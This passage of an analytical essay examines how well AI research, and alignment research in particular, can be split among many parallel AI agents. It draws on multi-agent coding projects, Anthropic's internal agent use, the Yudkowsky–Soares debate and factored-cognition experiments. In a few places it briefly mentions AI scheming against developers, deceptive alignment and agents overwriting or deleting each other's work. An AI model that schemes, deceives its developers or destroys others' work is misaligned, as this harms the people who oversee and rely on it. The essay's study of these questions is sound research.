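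Talking to each other can also make agents more alike. Wang and colleagues found that agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and they cite experiments in which language models conform more to larger majorities. Better models could also vary less from run to run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, scored well on their tasks but gave similar results each time, so extra runs added little. As its models improve, a laboratory might therefore gain less from adding a thousandth copy, even though each copy would be more useful on its own.

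### Assigned directions, separate teams and mixed models

Assigning different work to each agent is the remedy with the best evidence. Zhang and colleagues restarted their system from saved points and compared its progress with and without the Advisor's assignments. They gave each version another 100 million tokens and repeated each test three times.

| Task and starting point | Progress lost without assignments |
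|---|---|
| Faster program, early | 11% |
| Faster program, later | 46% |
| libexpat, early | 84% |
| libexpat, later | 53% |

The Advisor used at most about 0.5% of the tokens in the analysed runs, so coordinating a handful of Workers took very little compute. It also passed successes from one Worker to another. After one Worker improved how the program handled text, the Advisor asked another to build on that version and gave the rest other work. The score rose from 18.99 to 19.64.

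Workers did worse when they could read the full record and each other's programs. They made less progress in the shorter tests, and in one full-length run the final program needed 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 when Workers saw only what their own task required. Reading everything takes up an agent's attention, and it may draw agents toward the same solution.

Wang and colleagues found that, on three tasks, teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work did worse than both teams with a forum and agents working separately. In the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams with a forum. The manager replaced the forum, so workers had to wait for instructions and could learn about each other's findings only through the manager.

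The two results are consistent if assignments help isolated workers but don't make up for the loss of open discussion. The difference could also come from the models, because the Advisor used GPT-5.5, which is probably a better planner than the small model Wang and colleagues used. A test that adds a good planner while keeping the forum would help distinguish these explanations.

Splitting agents into small teams is another way to preserve variety. Teams of ten can settle on different approaches, and one team's mistakes don't spread to the other ninety agents, but neither do its useful discoveries. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen, small teams clearly beat agents working alone on only a few of eight tasks, because single agents often came close to the best available score.

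There is less evidence for mixing models. Wang and colleagues used a single model within each team, as did Zhang and colleagues in their main runs. In one test, Zhang and colleagues paired a GPT-5.5 Advisor with cheaper GPT-5.4 mini Workers. On a $100 budget, this team did slightly better than GPT-5.5 Workers at translating Git, a program that tracks changes to code, but worse at the processor task. The cheaper Workers could run more trials, so the test shows the effect of price rather than variety. Oyama and colleagues list the value of varied agents as an open question. A direct test would compare ten copies of one model with ten agents from several equally capable models, giving both teams the same budget and forum.

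## Reports from large groups of agents at work

Developers have also run groups of 16 to about 2,000 agents on real software projects and described what happened. Their accounts don't allow a reliable estimate of λ, because nobody ran the same project again with fewer agents. The developers also changed models, instructions and organisation as they went, and they all work for companies that sell AI coding tools. The accounts are most useful for showing where agents lost time and what helped them make progress again.

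### Twenty agents and one lock

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, described an attempt to build a web browser from scratch with hundreds of agents. In the first design, all agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file, where each checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, which kept the others out. Agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. His later, fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the figure as one to three. If twenty agents did the work of one to three, λ for that arrangement was between 0 and 0.37.

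Lin then removed the lock and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but revealed that agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the project as a whole.

The design that worked separates planning from coding. A root planner divides the project into tasks and can hand a whole area to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that assigned it. Workers don't communicate with each other. Earlier versions failed because every agent had to wait for the slowest worker, or because a single lead agent had so many duties that it stopped handing out enough work. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers had to go through it.

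A rule that every commit (a saved set of changes) had to be free of errors caused a similar jam. One typo could stop the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's work. Lin dropped the rule and accepted a small, steady number of errors, which an agent could clean up before a release.

The machine's disk then became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program at once. In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained parts. They spent far less time waiting for compilation, and throughput rose several-fold. Better task assignment could not have achieved this, because the loss came from the structure of the program.

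Lin wanted to learn whether ten times the computing power would produce ten times the useful output. He reports that token throughput grew in proportion to computing power and that the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. But tokens and commits measure activity rather than useful output, and a commit that repairs another agent's mistake counts as much as a new feature. In Simon Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin put the peak at about 2,000 agents, although his own post says most runs peaked at several hundred. The browser could load Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, but one agent had switched off JavaScript, which many websites need. The reorganisation clearly removed a severe loss, but how much loss remained is unknown.

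### Sixteen agents and one bug

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile Linux.

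Carlini used no planner. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file named after it, which served as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that tracked their changes forced the second to choose another. These locks seem to have worked much better than Cursor's. A single lock on a shared list makes all the agents wait for one another, while a separate lock for each task affects only agents that want the same task.

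At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each agent picked a different one. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small program. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Task locks couldn't prevent this, because the kernel was one giant task. During that stretch, 16 agents achieved no more than one would have, so λ was effectively zero.

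Carlini solved the problem with a new test. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug had to involve the files the agents' compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by giving some of those to GCC as well.

To see why this helps, suppose 20 of 2,000 files each trigger a different bug. With a full build, every agent ends up on the same bug. If each agent instead tests its own random group of 100 files, it finds one bug on average, and two agents that each find one bug have only a 1 in 20 chance of finding the same one.

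The goal, the model and the number of agents stayed the same, so most of the loss must have come from how the work was organised. The old test didn't reveal the bugs separately, even though they were separate. The new test was an advance in what Trammell calls parallelization technology. Some of the difficulty came from the task itself, since certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further technique to find them.

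Other problems seem to come from the model's limits rather than from poor coordination. To start on some processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. Carlini tried hard to fix this and several other faults but didn't fully succeed, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. More copies of the same model would probably not have helped.

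### Sixty-four agents and 16,000 errors

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a task that was much easier to divide. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Sumner used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, and the computing cost around $165,000 at list prices.

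The original program had 1,448 Zig files, and each could become one Rust file. Before the translation started, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to converting Zig patterns into Rust, and had agents work out how each part of the program should manage memory. Agents working on different files could then make compatible choices without talking to each other. Sumner also tested the process on three files before attempting the rest.

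The full run still went wrong within about two minutes. Agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or deleted all unsaved changes, including those of other agents. Sumner describes them as "stepping on each other". Economists use a similar phrase for duplicated work, but these agents were destroying each other's work. He banned the commands and divided the agents among four working copies, 16 to each, because a copy for every agent would have filled the disk.

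None of the translated code worked at first. After the agents removed circular dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner turned these errors into a queue. The workflow ran the compiler once for each part of the program and grouped the errors by file, so agents could fix different files without running slow checks of their own.

At the peak, 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote a fix, two looked for mistakes in it and one applied their corrections. So only a quarter of the agents were writing first versions at any time. The number of running agents is a poor guide to how many lines of work are moving forward, and checking can occupy most of a group even when no agent repeats another's work.

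The stages also had to happen in order, since the code had to exist before it could compile and had to compile before the agents could run the tests. The number of failing test files on Sumner's test servers fell from 972 to 23 in two days, but clearing the rest on Linux took another day and a half. The last failures may have been harder to fix, and 23 files were too few for each of the 64 agents to work on a separate one.

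Every test eventually passed on all six versions of the supported operating systems, and Sumner later found and fixed 19 new faults. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from running many copies and how much came from using a fast AI at all. To estimate λ, someone would have to repeat the translation with, say, four agents, using the same guide and tests.

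Sumner's remedies, like Carlini's, changed how the work was organised but not its goal, so much of the early loss was avoidable. However, in both projects a person noticed the problem and redesigned the work. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them. A laboratory with a million agents would need agents that could do this themselves.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

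In *AI is now building AI*, Anjaly Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic's progress has sped up far less than one might expect from that many agents.

In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. By September, it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic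 using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimates that the overall speed-up is about twofold, but thinks it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

A twofold gain from 30,000 agents could fit either a severe or a mild parallelization penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic has 1,000 human researchers, had no agents a year earlier, and got the whole 1.9-fold speed-up from agents. The implied λ then depends on how much work each agent does and how much research depends on labour. The last column gives labour and computing power equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden do.

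| Work done by one agent | Growth in total labour | λ if only labour matters | λ if labour has half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as a researcher | 31-fold | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| A tenth as much | 4-fold | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| A thirtieth as much | 2-fold | 0.93 | 1.85 |

The first row would match the pessimistic estimates from human research. The second is consistent with almost no loss if computing power matters as much as labour. A λ of 1.85 would mean that researchers become much more productive when more of them work in parallel, which suggests that the assumptions behind it are wrong. Nobody can use the count of 30,000 to choose between these values without knowing what an average agent contributes.

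Human supervision is another possible limit. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, identifies human code review as a bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law. If reviewers are fully occupied, adding agents only lengthens the queue, even if no two agents do the same work.

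Agents may also speed up only part of the job. In July, METR (2026) calculated what an eightfold rise in code output would mean for a researcher who used to spend half of the working day coding. One standard formula raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the time:

8^0.5 = 2.83

METR estimates that the researcher becomes only 2.83 times as productive, because the other half of the job hasn't sped up. The estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The real gain could be smaller still if AI writes longer code to do the same thing.

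Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that making every researcher work five times as fast would double overall AI progress. None of the gap between fivefold and twofold can come from crowding, because λ doesn't apply to faster work by the same people. If that guess is about right, limits such as scarce computing power for experiments can keep much of a large increase in labour from showing up in overall progress, even without any parallelization penalty.

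In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so they offer little support for the idea that most of the staff's gains disappear when combined.

METR's findings also give some reason to doubt that Anthropic has reached a ceiling on useful parallel work. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, partly to avoid helping competitors go faster. The speed-up is also uncertain, since the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement.

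### Software with tests and open research

The three software projects probably show parallel work under unusually good conditions. Bun's original code specified what each new file should do, and its tests made about 1.4 million checks on one operating system alone. Carlini had GCC, which already did what his agents' program was meant to do. Even Cursor's browser project had published web standards to follow. Agents could therefore work separately and find out quickly whether they had succeeded.

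Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback, and warns that agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests aren't nearly perfect. Lin's agents had vaguer instructions and sometimes spent their time on rarely used web features. The design of their first, simple browser also couldn't be extended into a full one. Hundreds of agents can quickly build on a poor design, which leaves more to replace when someone notices the problem.

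The compiler didn't use a new kind of design either. In a review that Willison (2026) summarised, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, compared the new compiler to a competent textbook implementation. Lattner argues that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important.

Open research often has no reference answer. If a new training method fails, researchers have no working version whose parts they can swap in to find the fault, and they may need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next. Much of the work in an AI laboratory is still ordinary engineering, such as making training programs faster, and the remedies from these projects should help there. But the projects are a poor guide to how well thousands of agents would divide a problem when nobody knows what a correct solution looks like.

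## The argument that alignment research divides less readily

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that faster economic growth might be bad because work on safe AI is harder to divide among researchers than work on unsafe AI. He thought that building an AI that keeps safe goals as it improves itself would require mathematical insights that build on one another. Developers of an unsafe AI could combine many separately made pieces, and would gain more from raw computing power. He therefore expected growth to speed up work on unsafe AI more, and said he would rather have unsafe AI due in 2055 than in 2035.

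The argument assumes that safe AI requires a long series of steps, while unsafe AI can be reached by many routes. Suppose a hundred different designs for an unsafe AI could each work, and a team working on any one of them would take 100 years on average, with success equally likely at any moment. A hundred teams on different designs would then see their first success after about one year, so nothing is lost by working in parallel. But if a theory of safe AI needs four discoveries that must be made in order, and each takes six years, the theory takes 24 years whether one team works on it or a hundred do.

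Yudkowsky's key premise is that alignment contains problems that need deep insight and are harder to divide among researchers than work on the wide range of designs that might produce an unsafe AI. He put the odds of this at between 2:1 and 4:1, or 67% to 80%, a personal judgment without data behind it. He thought there was even less reason to believe the opposite, that work on safe AI would divide more readily.

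### Replies from Christiano and Grace

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the argument needed five claims to be true at once:

- The type of AI that people build decides how the future goes.
- They will build it soon.
- A theory of stable goals decides which type they build.
- Serial depth is the main obstacle to that theory.
- A small rise in economic activity noticeably changes how parallel the research is.

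Christiano saw no reason to give any of these more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance of all of them together below 1%. Even allowing for some chance that the story was true, he estimated that 1% more economic output would make the future only 0.00002% worse. He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war would be far larger.

Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event, even a Moon landing that has already happened, look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He counted the claims about theory and serial depth as a single claim, and said he needed only the direction of the effect, however small the effect was. Christiano replied that splitting was fair here because Yudkowsky had described one specific path, and it could be wrong in many ways.

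Most of this dispute is about economic growth, but two of Christiano's objections concern how research divides. The first is that safety may not depend on a single theory. If there are many approaches to AI and only some are safe, researchers have to examine them in advance, and many people can share that work. The second compares AI to a dam. Engineers should understand a dam before they build it, but nobody thinks hiring more engineers makes that less likely. The comparison is weaker if people can build AI without understanding it, as Yudkowsky feared.

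Another participant noted that chip research already had plenty of money in 2013, while alignment research had very little. A field of ten people can probably double without much crowding, even if it could never use ten thousand. This advantage for alignment would disappear once both fields could run as many AI copies as they wanted.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth would make research less parallel. If productivity rises and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, each starting from scratch. Even a self-driving car would contribute, because it gives a researcher more time to think.

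Applied to AI researchers, Grace's point becomes a distinction between serial speed and the number of copies. A laboratory that used an efficiency gain to run more copies would be in the situation Yudkowsky feared. If it ran faster copies instead, its situation would be closer to the one Grace described.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Nate Soares, then the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, illustrated the claim with hypothetical numbers. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four 25-year chunks, none of which can be finished sooner by adding people.

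Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four taking the long chunks and the other 36 each doing five short ones. Adding more people would not make the work go faster. In Trammell's terms, λ is 1 up to a ceiling of 40 researchers. The average λ between one researcher and a thousand would be a misleading 0.53.

Soares used the model to criticise researchers who defend work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment even more. If unaligned AI as capable as people is 26 years away, the four long chunks, which take 25 years, can be finished in time. A project that completed all 900 divisible person-years of alignment work but brought that AI two years closer would leave only 24 years, which is too short for the long chunks.

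He chose these figures for illustration and says his real view is more complicated. His evidence for long chunks comes from the history of science. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to him to have needed one person to rethink a subject for years. He also thinks fields often advance by generations, with one generation working with slightly wrong concepts and the next learning enough from that work to replace them. A field that needed three of these rounds would struggle to finish in five years, no matter how many people joined.

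Some of that delay may be specific to humans, who take decades to train and tend to keep the ideas they grew up with. A new AI copy can start without the current project's notes, though it would still have the concepts it learned in training. A laboratory might have to train a different model to get a real change of perspective. That would take months rather than a generation, but the rounds of rethinking would still have to happen in order.

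Soares also observed that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time. A talented newcomer usually starts a new direction instead of speeding up an old one. He saw no synergy, for example, between the research programmes of Yudkowsky and Christiano. If every direction took 30 years to succeed, adding leaders wouldn't shorten the wait. He guessed that assistants and other support could make one leader about twice as fast.

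Extra leaders help somewhat if directions differ in length. Suppose each leader would need between 20 and 60 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. On average, one leader needs 40 years, the fastest of nine needs 24, and the fastest of 99 needs 20.4. This gives a λ of 0.23 for the step from one leader to nine, and only 0.07 from nine to 99.

Copies of a single leader could all work on one programme, but they would share blind spots, so copying might replace the problem Soares describes with duplicated effort.

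### The same model for capabilities

Readers of Soares's argument asked what the model would look like for capabilities research. Without that comparison, the toy model can't show a difference between the fields. Suppose capabilities research needs 10,000 person-years and its longest chunk also takes 25 years. Up to 400 researchers could then work on it at once, compared with only 40 on alignment, so alignment divides much less readily. But with unlimited researchers, both fields would still take 25 years.

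When neither field is short of researchers, the field with the shorter remaining chain of sequential steps finishes first. Soares's conclusion therefore requires alignment to have the longer chain. A lower limit on how many researchers can usefully work on alignment isn't enough.

One reader guessed that Soares expects unaligned AI to need few long chunks or none, because developers might build it by scaling up and refining current methods. The rapid rise in AI time horizons since 2023 fits that expectation, but it doesn't show how much of the rise depended on new ideas.

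Another reader objected that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are about the most serial work people do. The reader argued that engineering divides much better, as the speed of technological progress during wars suggests. A defender of Soares's view agreed about engineering but answered that alignment hasn't reached that stage, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. The defender thought a very large number of engineers could help once someone had found a workable framework.

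Alignment might also succeed without a complete theory, if researchers learn to align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next. These steps must also happen in order, but there is one per generation, so the chain needn't be much longer than the one in capabilities research. The plan fails if a new generation arrives before anyone has methods that work on it.

### What has to wait in alignment research

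Soares thinks that studying how existing models behave can easily be divided among many researchers, but that finding the right concepts can't. Most kinds of alignment research involve some of both.

Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave. A thousand agents can try a thousand attacks on the same model without talking to each other. The failures they find are easy to combine, because a laboratory only has to add each new one to a list, so the main loss is duplication. Passed tests are harder to combine into a conclusion, because even a thousand of them don't rule out an attack that nobody tried.

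Someone also has to decide what to test before the agents can start. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Researchers have to define it precisely enough to be confident that a test would detect it, and more agents running a badly designed test would not help.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into many features. Once researchers have trained one, different agents can examine different features at the same time. But somebody had to invent the tool first, and one participant in the discussion of Soares's argument suggested that finding the best way to interpret a type of network is serial work. The results are also difficult to combine because features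 act together, so correct descriptions of individual features may not explain why the model made a particular decision.

Researchers who work on training methods try to make models more honest, for example, or less inclined to flatter. As in the twelve-task project to make training cheaper, a laboratory can test many methods at once on small models, but it has to wait for the results before it tests the best ones on larger models and in combination.

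The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "scheming" to mean an AI's deliberate pursuit of power against its developers' wishes. He describes a case in which ordinary pre-training, the long first stage of training, produces scheming models. Researchers would then have to experiment with pre-training itself, and alignment experiments could take as long, and need as many chips, as experiments on capabilities.

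Scalable oversight means helping people judge AI work that is too difficult to check unaided, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Africa reports that research on debate at Google DeepMind went slowly even though the teams were strong and had access to automation. Many of the obstacles were hard to foresee, such as juries whose judgments were too closely correlated. If researchers discover each obstacle only after clearing the previous one, extra teams can't work on the later ones in the meantime. Some of this work also had to wait for better AI. Debate and related proposals date from 2018, and Carlsmith notes that advances in capabilities later made more of their assumptions testable.

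Even in theoretical research, several agents can prove the intermediate results once a researcher has stated a theorem and found a strategy for proving it. Choosing what to state is harder to divide. Africa asks how researchers should formalize a model's "persona", roughly its characteristic way of behaving. They could treat it as a pattern that the model's behaviour settles into, a hidden variable or a cluster in the model's internal activity. Three groups could develop the three ideas at once, but two of them might be wasting their time, and results from one framework might not carry over to another.

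Africa thinks AI can already help by suggesting, say, 20 possible definitions, but expects people to remain responsible for judging which one captures the real concern until at least late 2027. Africa expects only about a twofold gain. This is a personal forecast, and Africa says there is very little quantitative evidence on the question.

### What has to wait in capabilities research

Some capabilities research divides as well as red-teaming does. Agents can test different data mixtures, or different hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), on separate small models. They can then find the best choice by comparing the models on a single number, such as how accurately each one predicts text. The results combine imperfectly, because the best value of one setting can depend on another and can change as models get larger.

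The search for better network architectures goes through the same stages as the search for better alignment training methods. Full-scale training runs are much harder to divide. Each run is a long series of dependent steps, and a laboratory can afford only a few runs at once. If its researchers need to study one finished model before they design the next, no number of extra agents can remove the wait for each run to finish.

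Carlsmith also argues that capabilities researchers do more than repeat experiments until a metric improves. They have to form hypotheses, interpret results and choose what to try next, as other empirical scientists do. If current methods stopped producing gains, they too would need new ideas.

Some alignment work also can't start until capabilities work finishes. Suppose a model takes three months to train, and testing and repairing it takes another month even with unlimited agents. Capabilities researchers can begin training the successor during that month. Alignment work on each generation then finishes a month after its training. Testing early versions would shorten the delay, but the laboratory would still have to check the final one.

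### Experiments on dividing hard thinking

Factored cognition is the idea that people or AI systems can solve a hard problem by breaking it into small tasks, each of which can be done without knowing the whole problem. Alignment researchers became interested in it because they hoped to build powerful AI from many short pieces of thinking that humans could trust. Experiments on it also show how much is lost when nobody understands the whole problem.

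In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to somebody who hadn't seen the earlier work. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. That is 12 hours per solved puzzle, whereas one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is unfair to the relay, because 15 of the puzzles had five players or fewer before the experiment ended. The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient.

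One player in the relay remembers opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read what others had tried. On another puzzle, 41 people took turns and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. Players did best when someone had left them a job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The relay shows the loss from splitting up the thinking, which a group working in parallel would have in addition to any loss from crowding. It doesn't give a value of λ, because no two people worked on a puzzle at the same time.

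Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could divide the work of judging an argument. Experts read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and not the full review. Ought accepted a claim as true only if the judges' combined ratings supported every step.

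| What the judges were given | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 69% |

The divided judges did somewhat better than the roughly 51% they would have scored by answering "false" every time. But individual judges disagreed widely, and Ought chose the rules for combining their ratings after seeing the data. The score for the most divided arguments fell to 59% under one alternative rule and 55% under another.

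Missing context caused many of the errors. One review called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high-school students. The reviewer meant immature adults, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through the review. A quotation of about 200 characters couldn't replace context spread over a review of 5,000. Ought suggested larger arguments with more steps as a remedy but hadn't tested them.

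More steps also create more chances for error. EleutherAI, a research group, tried factored cognition with early language models on nested arithmetic and found that the models made more mistakes as the number of levels rose. If an answer depends on 100 steps and each is 99% reliable, the answer is right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability per step, it is right 90% of the time. More reliable models can therefore divide a problem more finely, as long as each piece includes the necessary context.

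One critic argued that ordinary businesses had already shown the limits of factored cognition. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but one person who knows both would usually write a better contract than the two working together. Another researcher replied that organisations lose much of their efficiency because their members have conflicting interests, which copies with the same goal wouldn't have. The critic answered that start-ups of about 20 people with a common goal still have many coordination problems. The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler also had a common goal, and all 16 fixed the same bug.

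None of this evidence is about alignment in particular. People lost time on programming puzzles and misjudged film reviews because they lacked context. A capabilities researcher who needs to understand a whole training system could have the same difficulty.

### Proposals for dividing theoretical work

Researchers who accept Soares's argument have looked for ways around it. One suggestion is to leave the theorist's chain of thought intact and give all other work to assistants, who could handle chores, search the literature and find experts to answer questions immediately. If a theorist spends half the working week on the central problem, this can at most double the speed of that work, which is also the gain Soares guessed for a well-supported leader.

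Another approach is to create a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, and assume that perhaps 1% will succeed. If the chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. However, the extra teams make success more likely but not necessarily sooner, because if each successful line of work takes ten years, the first success still comes after ten years.

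A reader of the relay results proposed that some participants only organise the notes, so that the next person could start quickly. This adds work, but it may save more than it adds if many people would otherwise have to read everything. Zhang and colleagues' Advisor did a similar job for their AI agents, which made more progress when they saw only what their own task required.

A more ambitious approach is to make theoretical ideas testable. Africa suggests tools that quickly turn a proposed definition into predictions about real models. Agents could then test 20 definitions at once and discard those that fail. Carlsmith suggests automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on debate to learn when it leads people to correct answers. Such tools would be parallelization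 technology in Trammell's sense.

This wouldn't work for every question. An experiment can show whether a model lies in situations researchers create, but it may not show whether a much more capable model would lie in a situation they can't create yet. They may have to decide before they can find out.

### Theory and measurable work

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. Some work has a clear numerical score, some resembles ordinary empirical science, and some is conceptual, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. He finds all three in alignment, and says that capabilities research also contains a good deal of ordinary science. He is writing about how hard research is to evaluate, but this also affects how well it divides among researchers. A thousand agents can each try an idea if testing it takes a minute, and the laboratory can keep whatever works,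 but if experts have to argue about each idea, most of the thousand will be waiting for evaluation.

Africa's categories of alignment work have counterparts in capabilities research:

| Kind of work | Alignment example | Capabilities example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear specification | Running standard evaluations on a new model | Testing a list of learning rates |
| Open-ended technical work | Working out what an internal feature represents | Finding out why a training run became unstable |
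| Turning a vague question into a precise one | Defining deceptive alignment | Deciding how to measure good research judgment |
| Choosing a direction | Deciding which threats matter most | Choosing a design for the next full-scale model |

In both fields, work in the top row should divide well and work in the bottom two rows should divide poorly, so a difference between the fields would come mainly from how much of each kind they need. Alignment probably needs more conceptual work, because some of its questions concern future systems that nobody can test yet. Capabilities researchers can more often train a model and see whether it performs better.

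Researchers disagree about how much more. Africa believes that formalization and strategic judgment are already the main bottleneck in alignment. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that, even without major conceptual advances that can't be tested, researchers can build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He expects safe superintelligence to require such advances later, but these AIs could then help make them.

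Under Amdahl's law, the share of work that can't be divided among researchers limits how much adding researchers can speed up a field. If that share is 20% for alignment and 5% for capabilities, unlimited AI researchers could make alignment research at most five times as fast and capabilities research at most 20 times as fast. If the share is 5% for both, the limit is 20 times for both. Nobody has measured either share, and both could change as tools improve.

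Yudkowsky's claim holds only in a narrower form. Research that nobody can test quickly divides less readily than research with a clear measure of success, so alignment as a whole is at a disadvantage only to the extent that it depends more than capabilities research on work that is slow to test. Some safety tasks can divide more readily than some capabilities tasks. A million extra agents could speed up red-teaming far more than they could speed up a full-scale training run, but they would help much less with deciding what the red team should look for.

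## Experiments with AI agents on alignment problems

Direct evidence on how AI agents divide alignment research comes mainly from two projects that Anthropic researchers worked on in 2026. In both, small teams of agents made rapid progress on problems that a program could score. Agents did much worse in a separate study of open-ended questions, where experts had to judge the results. None of the three studies measured λ, but they help explain when extra copies are useful.

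### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a stronger model on labels from a weaker model. Alignment researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model stands in for the human supervisors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred.

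The score is the "performance gap recovered":

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the best accuracy is 80%. A student that reaches 75% using only the teacher's labels scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The tasks differed, however, because the agents could invent new methods.

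Wen and colleagues also compared two teams of nine agents. They started each agent in one team with a different, loosely described research direction and let the agents in the other choose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The other team soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions.

Keeping the directions loose seemed to matter. In development runs, agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas resembled each other, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. An agent with only a loose direction could drop a bad idea after a quick test.

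Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment doesn't test this, because both teams had nine agents. The speedup may also be hard to achieve. If a thousand agents shared the 800 hours equally, each would have 48 minutes, while a single training run on these small models could take up to two hours. The agents in the experiment also improved their scores by learning from earlier attempts, which a thousand agents couldn't do if they all started at once.

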